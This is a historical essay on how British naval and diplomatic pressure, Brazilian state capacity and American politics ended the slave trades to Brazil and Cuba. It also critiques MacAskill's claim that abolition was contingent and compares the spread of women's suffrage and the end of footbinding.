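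The campaign depended on Parliament's continued support, which was never guaranteed. In 1850 the defeat of Hutt's motion left the government free to use the navy more aggressively, and within months British warships were seizing slave ships inside Brazilian waters. Hutt considered bringing a similar resolution in 1858. According to Hansard's *The slave trade resolution*, he decided against it because it was late in the session, many members had left London, and he did not want to disrupt delicate negotiations with another country.

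## What ended the slave trades to Brazil and Cuba

By the late 1840s Brazil and Cuba were the only large markets left for captives from Africa, and the British navy had failed to cut off either from the African side. In June 1850 British warships began raiding Brazilian ports, and within about three years the trade to Brazil had almost stopped. The trade to Cuba lasted until 1867. One power was enough only if Britain forced both markets to close. If the Brazilian and Spanish governments had their own reasons for closing them, or if some other country had to change first, British power explains less of the outcome.

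### A ban that Brazil did not enforce

Brazil became independent from Portugal in 1822 and wanted Britain to recognise it. In return Britain demanded commercial privileges and a treaty against the slave trade, which the two countries signed in November 1826. The treaty made the Brazilian trade illegal from March 1830. In November 1831 Brazil's parliament passed its own law, which banned slave imports and declared free any African landed after that date. Successive governments were unable or unwilling to enforce it. Graden estimates in *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* that traffickers landed 718,000 Africans between the passage of that law and 1851.

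The 1826 treaty against the Brazilian slave trade had no end date, but it gave the British navy only a temporary right to search Brazilian ships. That right came from an Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1817, which the new treaty had absorbed. Leslie Bethell explains in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade* that it would have lapsed in March 1830 if Palmerston had not used a separate article to extend it for fifteen years. When the extension ran out in 1845, the treaty remained in force, but Britain had no agreed way to enforce it at sea.

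Lord Aberdeen, then foreign secretary, found a way around this in the treaty's first article, which said that slave trading by Brazilians would be "deemed and treated as piracy". Any navy may seize pirates on the high seas, so the Aberdeen Act of 1845 let British warships capture Brazilian slave ships and take them before British courts, without a Brazilian judge. Aberdeen had earlier questioned the legality of raids in Africa, and *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010), a chapter of Bethell's book, describes him as more concerned than Palmerston with "at least the façade of legality".

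The legal argument was weak. Critics in the Commons pointed out that Brazil had never passed a law making the slave trade piracy, and Peel, the prime minister, replied that the treaty was enough. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article on the British campaign against the Brazilian trade, the government's law officers lost confidence in the Act after it had passed.

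Marginal Revolution credits the Act with helping to bring about Brazil's law of 1850. If so, the effect was slow. Graden reports that more enslaved Africans landed in Brazil in 1848 than in any part of the Americas in any earlier year.

### The crisis of 1850

Palmerston returned to the Foreign Office in 1846 and stepped up the campaign off Brazil in 1849, using regular intelligence from a well-placed local informant and ships that had been blockading Buenos Aires. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian ports and sending men ashore. They burned slave ships and traders' depots and, according to Kaufmann and Pape, pursued traders inland. At Paranaguá, in the south, a Brazilian fort and a British warship fired on each other. Rumours spread that Palmerston would blockade the whole coast or declare war.

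On 8 July most members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the young emperor, Pedro II, chaired a meeting of his advisory Council of State, which decided that Brazil could not sustain a long conflict. A blockade would paralyse trade, and customs duties supplied about half of the government's revenue. Slaves might take the chance to revolt. Brazil also expected a war with Argentina and didn't want to fight Britain at the same time. Paulino, the foreign minister, told the deputies that Brazil had little choice. He said that the rest of the civilised world had turned against the trade, and he asked, "can we resist the torrent?" No other state had come to Brazil's aid, although the legality of the British raids was doubtful.

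Brazil's parliament passed a new law against the trade in September 1850, and this time the government enforced it. Imports fell steeply by the end of the year and had almost stopped by 1853. Kaufmann and Pape write that Brazil "finally ratified" the 1826 treaty in September 1850, but that must be a mistake, because the treaty's ban had taken effect twenty years earlier.

### Explanations for Brazil's decision

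The popular account gives the navy all the credit. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who wrote that when Britain wanted Brazil to abolish the slave trade it "simply sent a gunboat". Bethell argued more cautiously in 1970 that British naval action greatly accelerated Brazil's own efforts, even if it was not the only thing that prompted them. In a later essay, *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*, he calls the decision to send the navy into Brazilian waters "largely responsible" for the new law and its enforcement. Eltis agrees, and the Brazilian historian Tâmis Parron made a new case for the importance of British pressure in 2018.

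Statements from the time are poor evidence, because everyone involved had a reason to favour one account. The British government and Brazil's opposition Liberals credited British pressure. The Brazilian government and British politicians who wanted to withdraw the patrols emphasised Brazil's own initiatives. A private remark by Pedro II is more useful. In January 1864 he instructed a new prime minister to think about the future of slavery, so that what had happened over the slave trade "does not happen again to us". Although he had chaired the decisive meeting in 1850, he described the end of the trade as something done to Brazil.

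Jeffrey Needell gives Brazilian politicians a larger part in ending the trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* reports his argument that the Conservatives who governed in 1850 "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". They represented planters and merchants, and had defended slavery in public. But they had spent more than a decade rebuilding a central government that had nearly collapsed, and a war with Britain could have destroyed it. Needell thinks a Liberal government would have protested and failed to stop the trade, and that British attacks would then have led to political chaos and fighting. Nobody can test that, but slave imports had soared while the Liberals governed from 1844 to 1848.

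Other historians emphasise resistance by the enslaved. Graden begins with January 1835, when about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police for three hours in the streets of Salvador, the capital of Bahia. In May that year Bahia's assembly asked the national parliament to stop the slave trade, which it called an even greater danger than the revolt. Such alarms became more frequent in the late 1840s. In 1848 police in the far south uncovered a plot that they believed involved 1,500 slaves, and found 200 muskets hidden at a farmhouse. The same year a committee of the Rio de Janeiro assembly reported that a secret society of slaves, organised in groups of fifty, planned to poison slave owners in the coffee districts. In March 1849 some 300 slaves in Espírito Santo revolted, demanding their freedom, and the authorities put down the revolt within two days.

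Graden has to explain why planters kept buying Africans if they were so afraid. Traffickers landed about a thousand Africans near Salvador within days of the 1835 revolt. Graden quotes Needell, who asks how terrified slaveholders could have been if they bought Africans "with such eagerness". Graden replies that planters had no other source of labour and put short-term profit ahead of later danger, that traffickers could bribe anyone who might stop them, and that some buyers were hurrying to stock up before Britain closed the trade. These are plausible reasons for buying in spite of fear. But if fear could coexist with record imports for years, something else has to explain why it prevailed in July 1850. Graden himself says it is hard to be sure how far fear influenced ministers.

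Some have also attributed the end of Brazil's slave trade to yellow fever. An epidemic reached Brazil's ports in 1849, and some people blamed slave ships for bringing it. The epidemic's timing fits abolition in 1850 better than that of the Salvador revolt. In *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, Needell (2002) reviewed the evidence on insurrection and yellow fever and questioned both explanations. The Council of State's reasons, as listed in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, include a slave revolt but not disease.

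### What the timing shows

| Years | British pressure | Brazilian government | Trade to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | Patrols with limited treaty rights | Weak, facing repeated provincial revolts | Illegal, but booming by the late 1830s |
| 1839–1842 | Seizures and raids off Africa without treaty rights | Regaining control of the provinces | Fell significantly |
| 1845–1848 | Aberdeen Act, but few ships to enforce it | Liberals in office for most of the period | Rose to a record |
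| 1849 | More ships off Brazil | Strong Conservative government | Close to the record |
| 1850–1853 | Raids inside Brazilian ports | Strong Conservative government | Almost ended |

*Compiled from *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* and Graden.*

Bethell's argument better explains the timing. The strong government was already in office in 1849, when imports were still close to their peak, so Brazil's new capacity to enforce a ban does not explain why it enforced one in 1850. Fear of revolt had been widespread since 1835, so it does not explain the timing either. The raids inside Brazilian waters were new, and the government gave way within weeks of them.

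Bethell and Needell both cite an internal memorandum in which Eusébio, the justice minister, authorised police action against local slave traders. They take it as evidence that Brazil had started to close the trade before Britain intensified its pressure in January 1850. It probably does show that some ministers wanted to act. But the Aberdeen Act had been in force for more than four years and Palmerston had already strengthened the squadron in 1849. Ministers could see that a British attack was likely if they did nothing, so acting before it came was still a response to that threat.

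Britain's earlier offensive achieved little without Brazilian help, because traffickers only had to wait for British policy to change. From 1839 Palmerston ordered the seizure of slave ships flying the Portuguese flag without Portugal's consent, and for about three years the Brazilian trade shrank. Then the government in London changed. In May 1842 the new government's law officers withdrew their support for raids on slave depots in Africa, and by July 1844 British officers had orders to make no captures in Brazilian or West African waters unless the local authorities agreed.

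Brazil might have been able to wait again in 1850. The exchange of fire at Paranaguá alarmed British naval officers on the Brazilian coast, and Britain was partly bluffing when it threatened to go further. Earlier that year, Russell and Palmerston had threatened to resign if Parliament voted to end the patrols. Even so, 154 members voted to end them, twice as many as in 1848, while 232 voted to keep them. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that if Brazil had not given in so quickly, political and legal opposition in Britain might well have ended the raids.

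### Why Brazilian enforcement worked

Naval patrols had to find slave ships along thousands of miles of coast. Thomas Buxton cited a rule of thumb among customs officers that smuggling cannot be suppressed when the profit exceeds 30 percent. Brazilian officials could instead act where Africans were sold, and the trade there was hardly hidden. In August 1850 a Rio newspaper published a complaint from Salvador's city council that everyone knew which ships in the harbour were about to leave for Africa, the traders' names, and the houses in the city where they kept newly landed Africans for sale.

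A trade this visible depended on officials who let it continue. Graden lists provincial governors, police, judges, juries and customs officers among the people traffickers could pay. A British captain could burn a ship in the harbour, but he could not replace a judge or watch every beach for years. The national government could do both if it wanted the trade to stop and the provinces obeyed.

If British warships had attacked in 1835, even a willing government in Rio might have been unable to close the slave trade, because its control over the provinces was weak. A reform of 1834 had given the provinces more power, and violent struggles for control followed. Five major provincial revolts broke out between 1832 and 1838. One southern province fought a ten-year war of secession, and in Pará, in the north, perhaps a fifth of the population died. Local planters and merchants controlled much of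 the National Guard. After 1837 the Conservatives took back control of the local courts, restored the Council of State and expanded the police. Customs revenue helped to pay for a navy that could join the patrols against the trade.

The 1850 settlement also required fairly little of the planters. They kept the Africans they had bought illegally since 1831, and a law of 1871 finally settled those people's legal status in the owners' favour. Planters had bought more captives in the previous three years than in any other three, which must have made the ban easier to accept. They could also buy slaves from other parts of Brazil, and over the next twenty years an internal trade moved 5,000 to 6,000 people a year, mainly to the coffee provinces. Many planters were in debt to the slave traders, who were often Portuguese, and Paulino told the deputies that these traders had made most of the profit.

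Brazil consented to end the slave trade in 1850, but there is little sign that its views on slavery had changed. It had individual critics of slavery but no organised abolitionist movement, and in 1852 its parliament rejected a bill for gradual emancipation. The government acted to protect its revenue, its authority and its standing abroad. It would be a stretch to say that it had independently judged the slave trade to be wrong, even though Britain could not have succeeded without its cooperation.

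### Cuba and American protection

Cuba was a smaller market than Brazil, with some 300,000 to 400,000 slaves in the middle of the century against at least two million, but Britain found it harder to close. Spain had signed treaties against the trade, but its officials in Havana let slave ships land. In 1840 abolitionists persuaded the British government to appoint David Turnbull, one of their own, as consul-general in Havana. He was to press the authorities to register existing slaves, so that the mixed court could identify and free anyone smuggled in later. Kaufmann and Pape call the effort a disaster. After a bloody slave revolt in 1844 the authorities turned on the island's free black population, and a law of 1845 forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves, which gave planters more legal protection than they had before Turnbull arrived.

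Britain could have tried in Cuba what had worked in Brazil. McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, shows that Palmerston pressed countries harder or more gently according to where he placed them on a "scale of civilisation". The ability to retaliate also mattered, and Cuba had a powerful neighbour in the United States. In 1858 British warships began to pursue slave traders in Cuban waters. The reaction in the United States was so harsh that British ministers withdrew the ships, fearing that the Americans might seize the island.

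Britain was at least as strong at sea in 1858 as in 1850, and Cuba was a colony of a weak European state. But the United States was ready to quarrel with Britain over Cuba, whereas no government had been willing to help Brazil in 1850. If the United States had annexed Cuba, Britain's treaties with Spain would no longer have applied there, and the slave states of the American South would have gained a rich new territory. Britain had also backed down in 1841, after claiming a right to board ships under the American flag just to check whether they were entitled to fly it.

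The American Civil War, rather than British persistence, ended this resistance. In April 1862 Britain and the United States signed a treaty that let each navy search suspected slave ships under the other's flag. Senators from the seceding states, who could have helped to block it, had left Washington. Abraham Lincoln's government opposed the spread of slavery, but it also badly wanted to keep Britain from siding with the South, so the treaty doesn't show how much of the American change was moral.

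Spain then banned slave imports into Cuba in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape say that the ban came "under British coercion", but their account of British action in Cuban waters ends with the withdrawal of 1858. After that, they mention only the American treaty and the ban itself. Britain had been pressing Spain for half a century, and this presumably still had some effect. By 1867, however, the United States had also abolished slavery, which left Cuba and Brazil as the last big slave societies in the Americas. This worried slaveholding governments elsewhere. Pedro II opened his instructions of 1864 by saying that events in the American Union required Brazil to think about the future of slavery. Spain probably drew a similar lesson, although the five years between the treaty and the ban leave room for other causes.

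For the Cuban trade to end when it did, it seems a second great power, the United States, had to change its position first. Britain might eventually have risked a war over the island, but in 1858 it chose not to. American power alone would not have been enough either, and the treaty of 1862 worked partly because Britain already had the ships, courts and treaties to make use of it.

### The 80 percent claim

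Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the slave trade, but they give no calculation. In the footnote, they cite one page of Eltis, from a passage they use elsewhere for import figures, and a dozen pages of Bethell about the Aberdeen Act of 1845 rather than the crisis of 1850.

The SlaveVoyages estimates offer a rough check on Kaufmann and Pape's figure. Slave ships took about 71,000 people a year from Africa between 1826 and 1850 and about 14,000 a year between 1851 and 1866, a fall of 80 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since Kaufmann and Pape were probably adding up markets over a longer period. But about nine-tenths of the fall was in Portuguese and Brazilian shipping, so their figure is believable if Britain gets all the credit for closing the Brazilian market. Cuba hardly affects the figure, because even if every captive taken after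 1850 had gone there, they would make up only 6 percent of all the people taken after 1800.

The trade's collapse in the early 1850s required both British raids and Brazilian enforcement. Without the raids, the Brazilian government would probably have put off acting, and without the government's enforcement, traffickers would have outlasted the raids. Nearly all of the fall therefore depended on each of them, so there is no sensible way to assign 80 percent to one and divide the rest among everyone else. The estimate is reasonable as the share of the trade that ended when it did because Britain intervened, but wrong as the share that Britain ended by itself. The word "direct" is especially hard to defend, because the officials who kept Brazil's ports closed after 1850 worked for the Brazilian government.

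## Whether abolition would have come without Britain

The slave trade to Brazil collapsed in the early 1850s because of British raids, but it might have ended later without them. Britain only hastened the end of slavery and the slave trade if both would have ended anyway; otherwise, abolition depended heavily on one country's politics.

The philosopher William MacAskill leans towards the latter view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He discusses abolition partly because he worries that a society's values could one day become fixed. He asks how contingent abolition was, meaning how far it depended on a small number of specific actions. *Jane Eyre* was very contingent, since nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë hadn't. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, probably wasn't, because if one group of hunters had spared the last of them, another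 would have killed them later.

### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill starts by claiming that slavery was common through most of history and showed no general tendency to die out. Western Europeans replaced slavery at home with serfdom and then with free labour, but went on to enslave Africans overseas on a huge scale. In parts of Eastern Europe, serfdom became harsher after the Black Death. In China, several rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it came back under later dynasties. By one estimate, a third of the people in Liaodong province were slaves in 1626. China did not abolish slavery for good until 1909.

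He then argues that economic change would not have ended slavery. Drescher showed that slavery was still very profitable when the British attacked it. Machines might eventually have reduced the demand for slaves, but mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Slave owners had also always found other uses for slaves, such as domestic service and sex, and in ancient Greece some slaves worked in banking and the civil service.

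MacAskill also does not think a belief in liberty was bound to end slavery, because people can hold inconsistent values for a very long time. The United States, for example, was still conscripting men to fight in Vietnam in the 1970s. From 1901, Mississippi ran a prison, Parchman Farm, as a profitable plantation with convicts in place of slaves, and its worst practices lasted until the 1970s.

His last premise is that abolition essentially happened once, spreading around the world from one movement. Events that could easily have gone differently helped that movement. He cites Brown on the American Revolution, and the historian Michael Taylor, who thinks British emancipation could have come decades later. In 1824 Thomas Buxton would reportedly have been content if slavery ended within seventy years. Even with British pressure, slavery remained legal in Ethiopia until 1942 and in Saudi Arabia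 until 1962.

MacAskill asks readers only to be open to the idea that abolition was contingent, and he sees some merit in the opposing view that the growth of liberal ideas made it very likely.

The main weakness of MacAskill's argument is that it rules out causes one at a time. He shows that neither machines nor liberal ideas had to end slavery, but causes too weak on their own can be strong enough together. Machines might have left fewer people with money invested in slavery, while wider voting rights added voters who owned no slaves and revolts made slaves more expensive to hold.

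He also has to show how long slavery would have lasted, because an end that wasn't inevitable in 1833 might still have been very likely by 1900. The blogger Scott Alexander raises this problem in a *Book Review* of MacAskill. Alexander accepts that abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but he wonders if they were just "the leading edge of a social movement" that would have found other activists if they had faltered.

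### Brown's judgments

MacAskill relies heavily on *Moral Capital*, in which Brown calls the British movement "a historical accident". Brown is more guarded in interviews. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove or disprove claims about what would have happened without the movement, though he thinks the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he is "not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He objects only to treating abolition as a natural part of modernisation.

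These statements are less inconsistent than they look, because they address different periods. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown was answering a question about the abolitions of the 1850s to 1870s, when Britain had been pressing other countries for decades. With 80,000 Hours, he was looking forward from the middle of the eighteenth century, and said the unlikely step was the start of a movement. He thinks that once every generation in Britain and the United States was arguing about slavery, some kind of crisis was going to come by the late nineteenth century. On this account, luck mattered most when the movement began, and much less when Parliament voted twenty years later.

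Brown also has a shorter delay in mind than MacAskill does. He sees no reason why slavery couldn't have lasted into the twentieth century, perhaps well into it, whereas MacAskill thinks it could still be legal and widespread today. Both are claims about what was possible, and Brown doesn't say when he would have expected slavery to end.

Wyman-McCarthy also notes, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasises the choices activists made. If the moment mattered most, someone else would probably have taken Thomas Clarkson's place in 1787, but Clarkson would have got nowhere in 1750. Brown similarly says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

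Historians can still ask this question despite Brown's caution about counterfactuals, because their explanations already depend on them. An essay on the history website Bunk cites Max Weber's point that every causal claim about the past contains an implicit counterfactual. Brown's own thesis, that the American Revolution made the British movement possible, implies that the movement would not have appeared when it did without the Revolution.

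The world might still have had abolitionists without British abolition. Benjamin Lay, the hero of MacAskill's account, campaigned in Pennsylvania, which passed its emancipation law before the London committee met, and Brown thinks Massachusetts might have acted alone. But the world would have lacked a great power willing to send warships and diplomats against the trade.

The American movement might then have ended American slavery without British help. The New York Review of Books reports that many historians now think there would have been no Civil War without a strong Anglo-American abolitionist movement. It is hard to say how much of that strength came from the British side. Without British emancipation to point to, American abolitionists would have had a weaker case and southern planters less to fear.

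### Other routes to the end of slavery

Abolitionism and the Industrial Revolution both took off in Britain at about the same time. Brown accepts that historians have not settled how the two were connected, but he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. This is a good argument against the idea that owners would have lost interest in slavery, but a weaker one against the idea that they would have lost the power to keep it. If Brown had to defend an economic explanation, he would look at people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented the privileges of slaveholders. Industrial growth increased their number. But the United States also had many such people, and it remained a slaveholding republic for more than seventy years.

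Brown rejects the idea that societies turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He also questions whether a growing dislike of cruelty explains abolition, because the campaign helped to create that dislike. For example, the Royal Navy turned against flogging sailors partly because of the campaign against whipping slaves. Modern humane values may therefore be one result of abolition, so they don't show that it was coming anyway.

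Industry can also coexist with forced labour. MacAskill points out that forced labourers, at their peak, made up about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce, and that the Soviet camps held six million people in 1946. Both systems were fairly short-lived, but it took a world war to end the German one.

The spread of ideas about rights is a stronger candidate. MacAskill attributes to Eltis the view that once people believed they had an equal right not to be coerced, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. In France, Montesquieu and Condorcet had both denounced it. MacAskill replies that the French campaign grew out of the British one, because Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the Amis des Noirs after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. But the fact that the French copied a British form of organisation doesn't show that they would never have organised without it. The rebels of Saint-Domingue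 also did more than Brissot's society to bring about the French decree of 1794 abolishing slavery.

MacAskill says little about those rebels. He quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance are not mysterious, and focuses on the more surprising fact that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Abraham Lincoln, and doesn't recall the book mentioning the American Civil War. He writes that MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and payments to slave owners.

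Slave resistance was too constant to explain the timing of the British movement, but it could still have made emancipation likely eventually, even without Britain, if it needed only an opportunity. Enslaved people had the best chance when war divided or exhausted their rulers, as in Saint-Domingue, and the nineteenth century would have had wars without British abolitionists. Several of its wars did lead to emancipation. Bolívar promised emancipation when he needed Haitian arms, Lincoln needed to beat the South, and a war of independence in Cuba made slavery a military liability for Spain. Lincoln and the Spanish government acted after decades of antislavery campaigning, which made emancipation easier to choose. Bolívar made his promise mainly because of Haiti, so his is the clearest case of a route to emancipation that didn't depend on Britain.

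Schliesser also thinks MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was and neglects earlier opposition to it. He mentions the many cultures that did without slaves, the early Stoics, who were arguably against slavery, and Thomas Tryon, an English writer whom Lay admired. The cultures without slaves weaken the claim that slavery was a human default, though few of them can have had to choose whether to give up a profitable plantation system. The earlier writers could support either side, because they show that the idea of opposing slavery kept coming up, but also that it could do so without leading to abolition.

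*What We Owe the Past*, an article in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of turning Eric Williams into a straw man. It points out that MacAskill's book uses the word "capitalism" only when giving the title of Williams's book, and that MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis. The complaint about Blackburn may be unfair. Williams had several theses, and Blackburn was writing about the making of New World slavery, so he probably meant the claim that profits from slavery helped British industry. A historian can accept that claim and still reject Williams's explanation of abolition.

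The same article makes a better point about Lay. His biographer, Marcus Rediker, describes his opposition to slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace, and MacAskill leaves this out. If Lay was reacting to commercial society, he looks less like a lucky accident, because a society that kept becoming more commercial would probably have produced more people like him.

### How much a single movement proves

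80,000 Hours argues in its notes to the Brown interview that if abolition had been inevitable, there should have been several independent movements, so that another could have succeeded if one failed. There was only one lasting movement, which 80,000 Hours calls "a big clue" that opposition to slavery was contingent.

The inference is reasonable for the period before the 1780s. Slave societies had existed for thousands of years, many of them with little contact with one another, and none produced a lasting campaign to end slavery everywhere, so such a campaign must have been very unlikely under their conditions. But those societies had no mass-produced pamphlets or national petition campaigns, and little experience of free labour as the normal way to run an economy. No ancient society used electricity either, yet MacAskill treats electricity as more or less inevitable once people had the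 idea.

The absence of a second independent movement after the 1780s is weak evidence about whether one would have arisen without Britain, because there was almost no time for one to form. Brissot founded his society within a year of the London committee, and from then on any new campaign in Europe or the Americas was likely to know about the British one.

Suppose ten countries had reached the right conditions, and news of a first movement took three years to reach the other nine. The table compares two invented worlds, one where a movement would almost certainly appear and one where it probably would not.

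| Yearly chance of a movement in each country | Chance of at least one within 50 years | Chance that no second movement starts before the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Almost 100 percent | 58 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 39 percent | 97 percent |

*Illustrative figures, assuming that the countries do not influence each other until the news arrives.*

Once a first movement has appeared, the lack of a second is 1.7 times as likely in the world of rare movements as in the other. But the first movement was much less likely to appear there. Overall, the chance of seeing exactly one independent movement is about 38 percent in the world of rare movements and 58 percent in the other, so seeing only one slightly favours the view that abolition was coming anyway. If news had taken ten years to travel, exactly one movement would have been about twice as likely in the world of rare movements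 as in the other. A single movement is therefore stronger evidence that abolition was contingent the more isolated the countries were.

Britain pressed for the later bans in Portugal, Brazil and Spain, so we can't tell from them whether abolition was likely or unlikely without Britain. Nobody saw what those countries would have done if left alone. Anthropologists face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem, when they compare societies that have influenced each other. When Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in many societies in the 1880s, Francis Galton asked how many had borrowed their customs from each other.

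The count also depends on what qualifies as one movement. Wyman-McCarthy notes that historians increasingly study overlapping abolitionist movements instead of a single one. Pennsylvania's Quakers and the London committee could count as two movements or as two branches of one. Haiti's rebels were certainly separate from both, so the total is one only if "movement" is defined to exclude people who free themselves.

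### What follows if Britain was lucky

If abolition was highly contingent, Britain mattered more to it, but Britain's example is a weaker argument for relying on one power. Such reliance makes sense only if the power is both able to correct a wrong and likely to try, and British naval strength is evidence only of the ability. People study Britain because it turned against the slave trade, but Spain, Portugal and the Dutch Republic had each been a leading sea power before it, and none of them did the same.

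Suppose a leading power has a one-in-ten chance of turning against a given wrong within a century. A world that depends on that power alone has at best a one-in-ten chance of correcting the wrong. With five independent powers, the chance that at least one of them turns is about 41 percent. The true gain would be smaller because the European empires were not fully independent. They shared the same trade and many of the same excuses. The power that turns must also be able to make the others follow, and Denmark, for instance, could not have closed Brazil's ports. Dividing power among more states makes it more likely that one will turn against the wrong, but it may leave that state too weak to end it.

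If abolition was likely anyway, Britain's record looks less like luck, but it is also a weaker example of what one power can do, because Britain only brought forward a change that others would have made. A defender of a single dominant power could answer that Britain itself was likely to turn against the trade because of its free churches, its newspapers and its competitive politics. That may be right, but it is an argument for those features, which a different dominant power might lack. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) cite the possible contingency of past moral progress as a reason to doubt that societies will converge on good values by themselves.

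### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

MacAskill says that if different groups of liberal thinkers came to oppose slavery independently, that would be strong evidence that liberal ideas made abolition likely. Historians could look for such groups in the decades before 1787 by tracing who had read whom, as they have done for Benezet's influence on Wesley. A French or Spanish campaigner who came to oppose slavery without reading Quaker pamphlets would be stronger evidence than ten who corresponded with Clarkson.

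Evidence from outside the Atlantic world could also help answer this question. Anthropologists have a standard sample of 186 cultures, chosen to minimize shared ancestry and borrowing, and a sample like this could show how often people gave up slavery before Europeans pressed them to. China's repeated attempts at reform are especially useful because Britain had no part in them. They suggest that rulers could turn against slavery for their own reasons, but that the change didn't last without a movement behind them.

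The end of serfdom is the closest thing to a second test of whether abolition needed Britain. Rulers in Prussia, Austria and Russia freed their serfs in the nineteenth century, largely because they thought serfdom made them weak in war. If their papers showed that they had little interest in British or American antislavery, military competition would look like a plausible way for slavery to have ended without Britain. But if they had British emancipation in mind, the end of serfdom would be another case that wasn't independent of British influence.

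Slave prices might show whether owners expected slavery to end. Someone who bought a young child was paying for work that would begin years later, so the ratio of children's prices to adults' reflected how long buyers thought slavery would last. If the ratio fell where abolitionists posed no threat, that would suggest owners expected slavery to end for economic reasons. If it held steady in Cuba or the American South while industry grew around them, the people with the most money at stake did not expect industrialisation to end slavery in their lifetimes.

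## Whether other moral changes spread from one power or from many

Abolition is one case, so even a complete account of it couldn't show whether moral corrections usually need a great power behind them. Women's suffrage, the end of footbinding in China and the ban on widow-burning in India make useful comparisons. Each change originated somewhere, was adopted and then spread, but a dominant power played a different part in each. The comparison should also include practices that dominant powers spread and that many people now regard as wrong.

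### Women's suffrage

In 1880 almost no women could vote in national elections. The first places to give women the vote were small or only partly self-governing. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, lists the Isle of Man in 1881, several states in the American West, New Zealand and Australia. None of them could have forced other countries to follow. Yet by 1930 more than thirty countries had given women the vote on the same terms as men, and since 1950 every new constitution that lets men vote has also let women vote.

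The idea of women's suffrage came from several countries and partly from abolition itself. According to Origins' *The International History of the U.S. Suffrage Movement*, abolitionism helped American suffragists think of women's rights as universal, and they took inspiration from the American, French and Haitian revolutions.

*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) examines how 133 countries adopted women's suffrage between 1890 and 1990. Over the century, conditions inside each country mattered less and international links mattered more. Late adopters are therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, just as the later abolitions are. But they usually faced milder pressure than Brazil did. In 1923 a Guatemalan delegate raised women's rights at a conference of the Pan-American Union, an association of governments in the Americas, and women in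 Santiago lobbied the other delegates until they passed a resolution. Five years later women's organisations got the union to set up a permanent commission on the subject. Most Latin American countries gave women the vote in the following decades without being blockaded.

Teele finds that a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that have it. In another 44 percent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Most of the imposed cases came late, and some of the powers responsible had been slow to give their own women the vote. France, for example, did not do so until around the end of the Second World War.

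Teele's explanation for the gradual cases resembles the account of British abolition as a product of party rivalry. Politicians in close contests supported women's suffrage when they expected women to vote for them, and suffrage movements informed them about how women might vote. Conservatives did this as readily as others. In a sample of thirty-two countries, the leaders in office when suffrage passed were split almost evenly between left, centre and right. In Chile, conservatives hoped that women would vote as the Catholic Church wished.

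Women's suffrage could spread without an enforcer because one country's refusal did not undo another's reform. Portuguese and Brazilian ships took over Britain's business when it gave up the slave trade, but no country responded to New Zealand letting women vote by taking the vote away from its own women. A reform like this can start and survive in any country. But nobody can hurry the last holdouts. Switzerland gave men a lasting right to vote in 1848, before any other country, but did not give women the vote until 1971.

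### Footbinding

For centuries, Chinese mothers broke and bound their daughters' feet, starting when the girls were about six to eight. They aimed for a foot about four inches long, and the binding usually disabled the girls for life. In 1835, between 50 and 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the place.

The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and did not bind feet themselves, opposed footbinding for more than two hundred years with almost no effect. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) reports that their attempt to abolish it in 1665 failed completely despite severe penalties, and that another edict failed in 1847.

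Mackie explains this as a problem of coordination. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry, and many continued even though they disliked it. Suppose a hundred families marry among themselves and all of them bind. A family that stops alone may be unable to find its daughter a husband. But if thirty families promise not to bind their daughters and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, each daughter has about thirty possible husbands. Parents who care enough about their daughters' health will accept the smaller number. Each new family that joins makes the promise easier for the others to keep. Eventually there are so many willing husbands that even families who never promised do better by not binding. Spreading information about the harm lowers both the number of families needed to start the promise and the number needed before the rest have reason to stop.

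Missionaries in China founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, for their converts, and borrowed the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also told people that no other country bound women's feet and that China was losing face abroad. The new republic banned the practice in 1912, after opinion had begun to turn. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the reported share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls reaching the age for binding, since adult women's bound feet could not have returned to normal.

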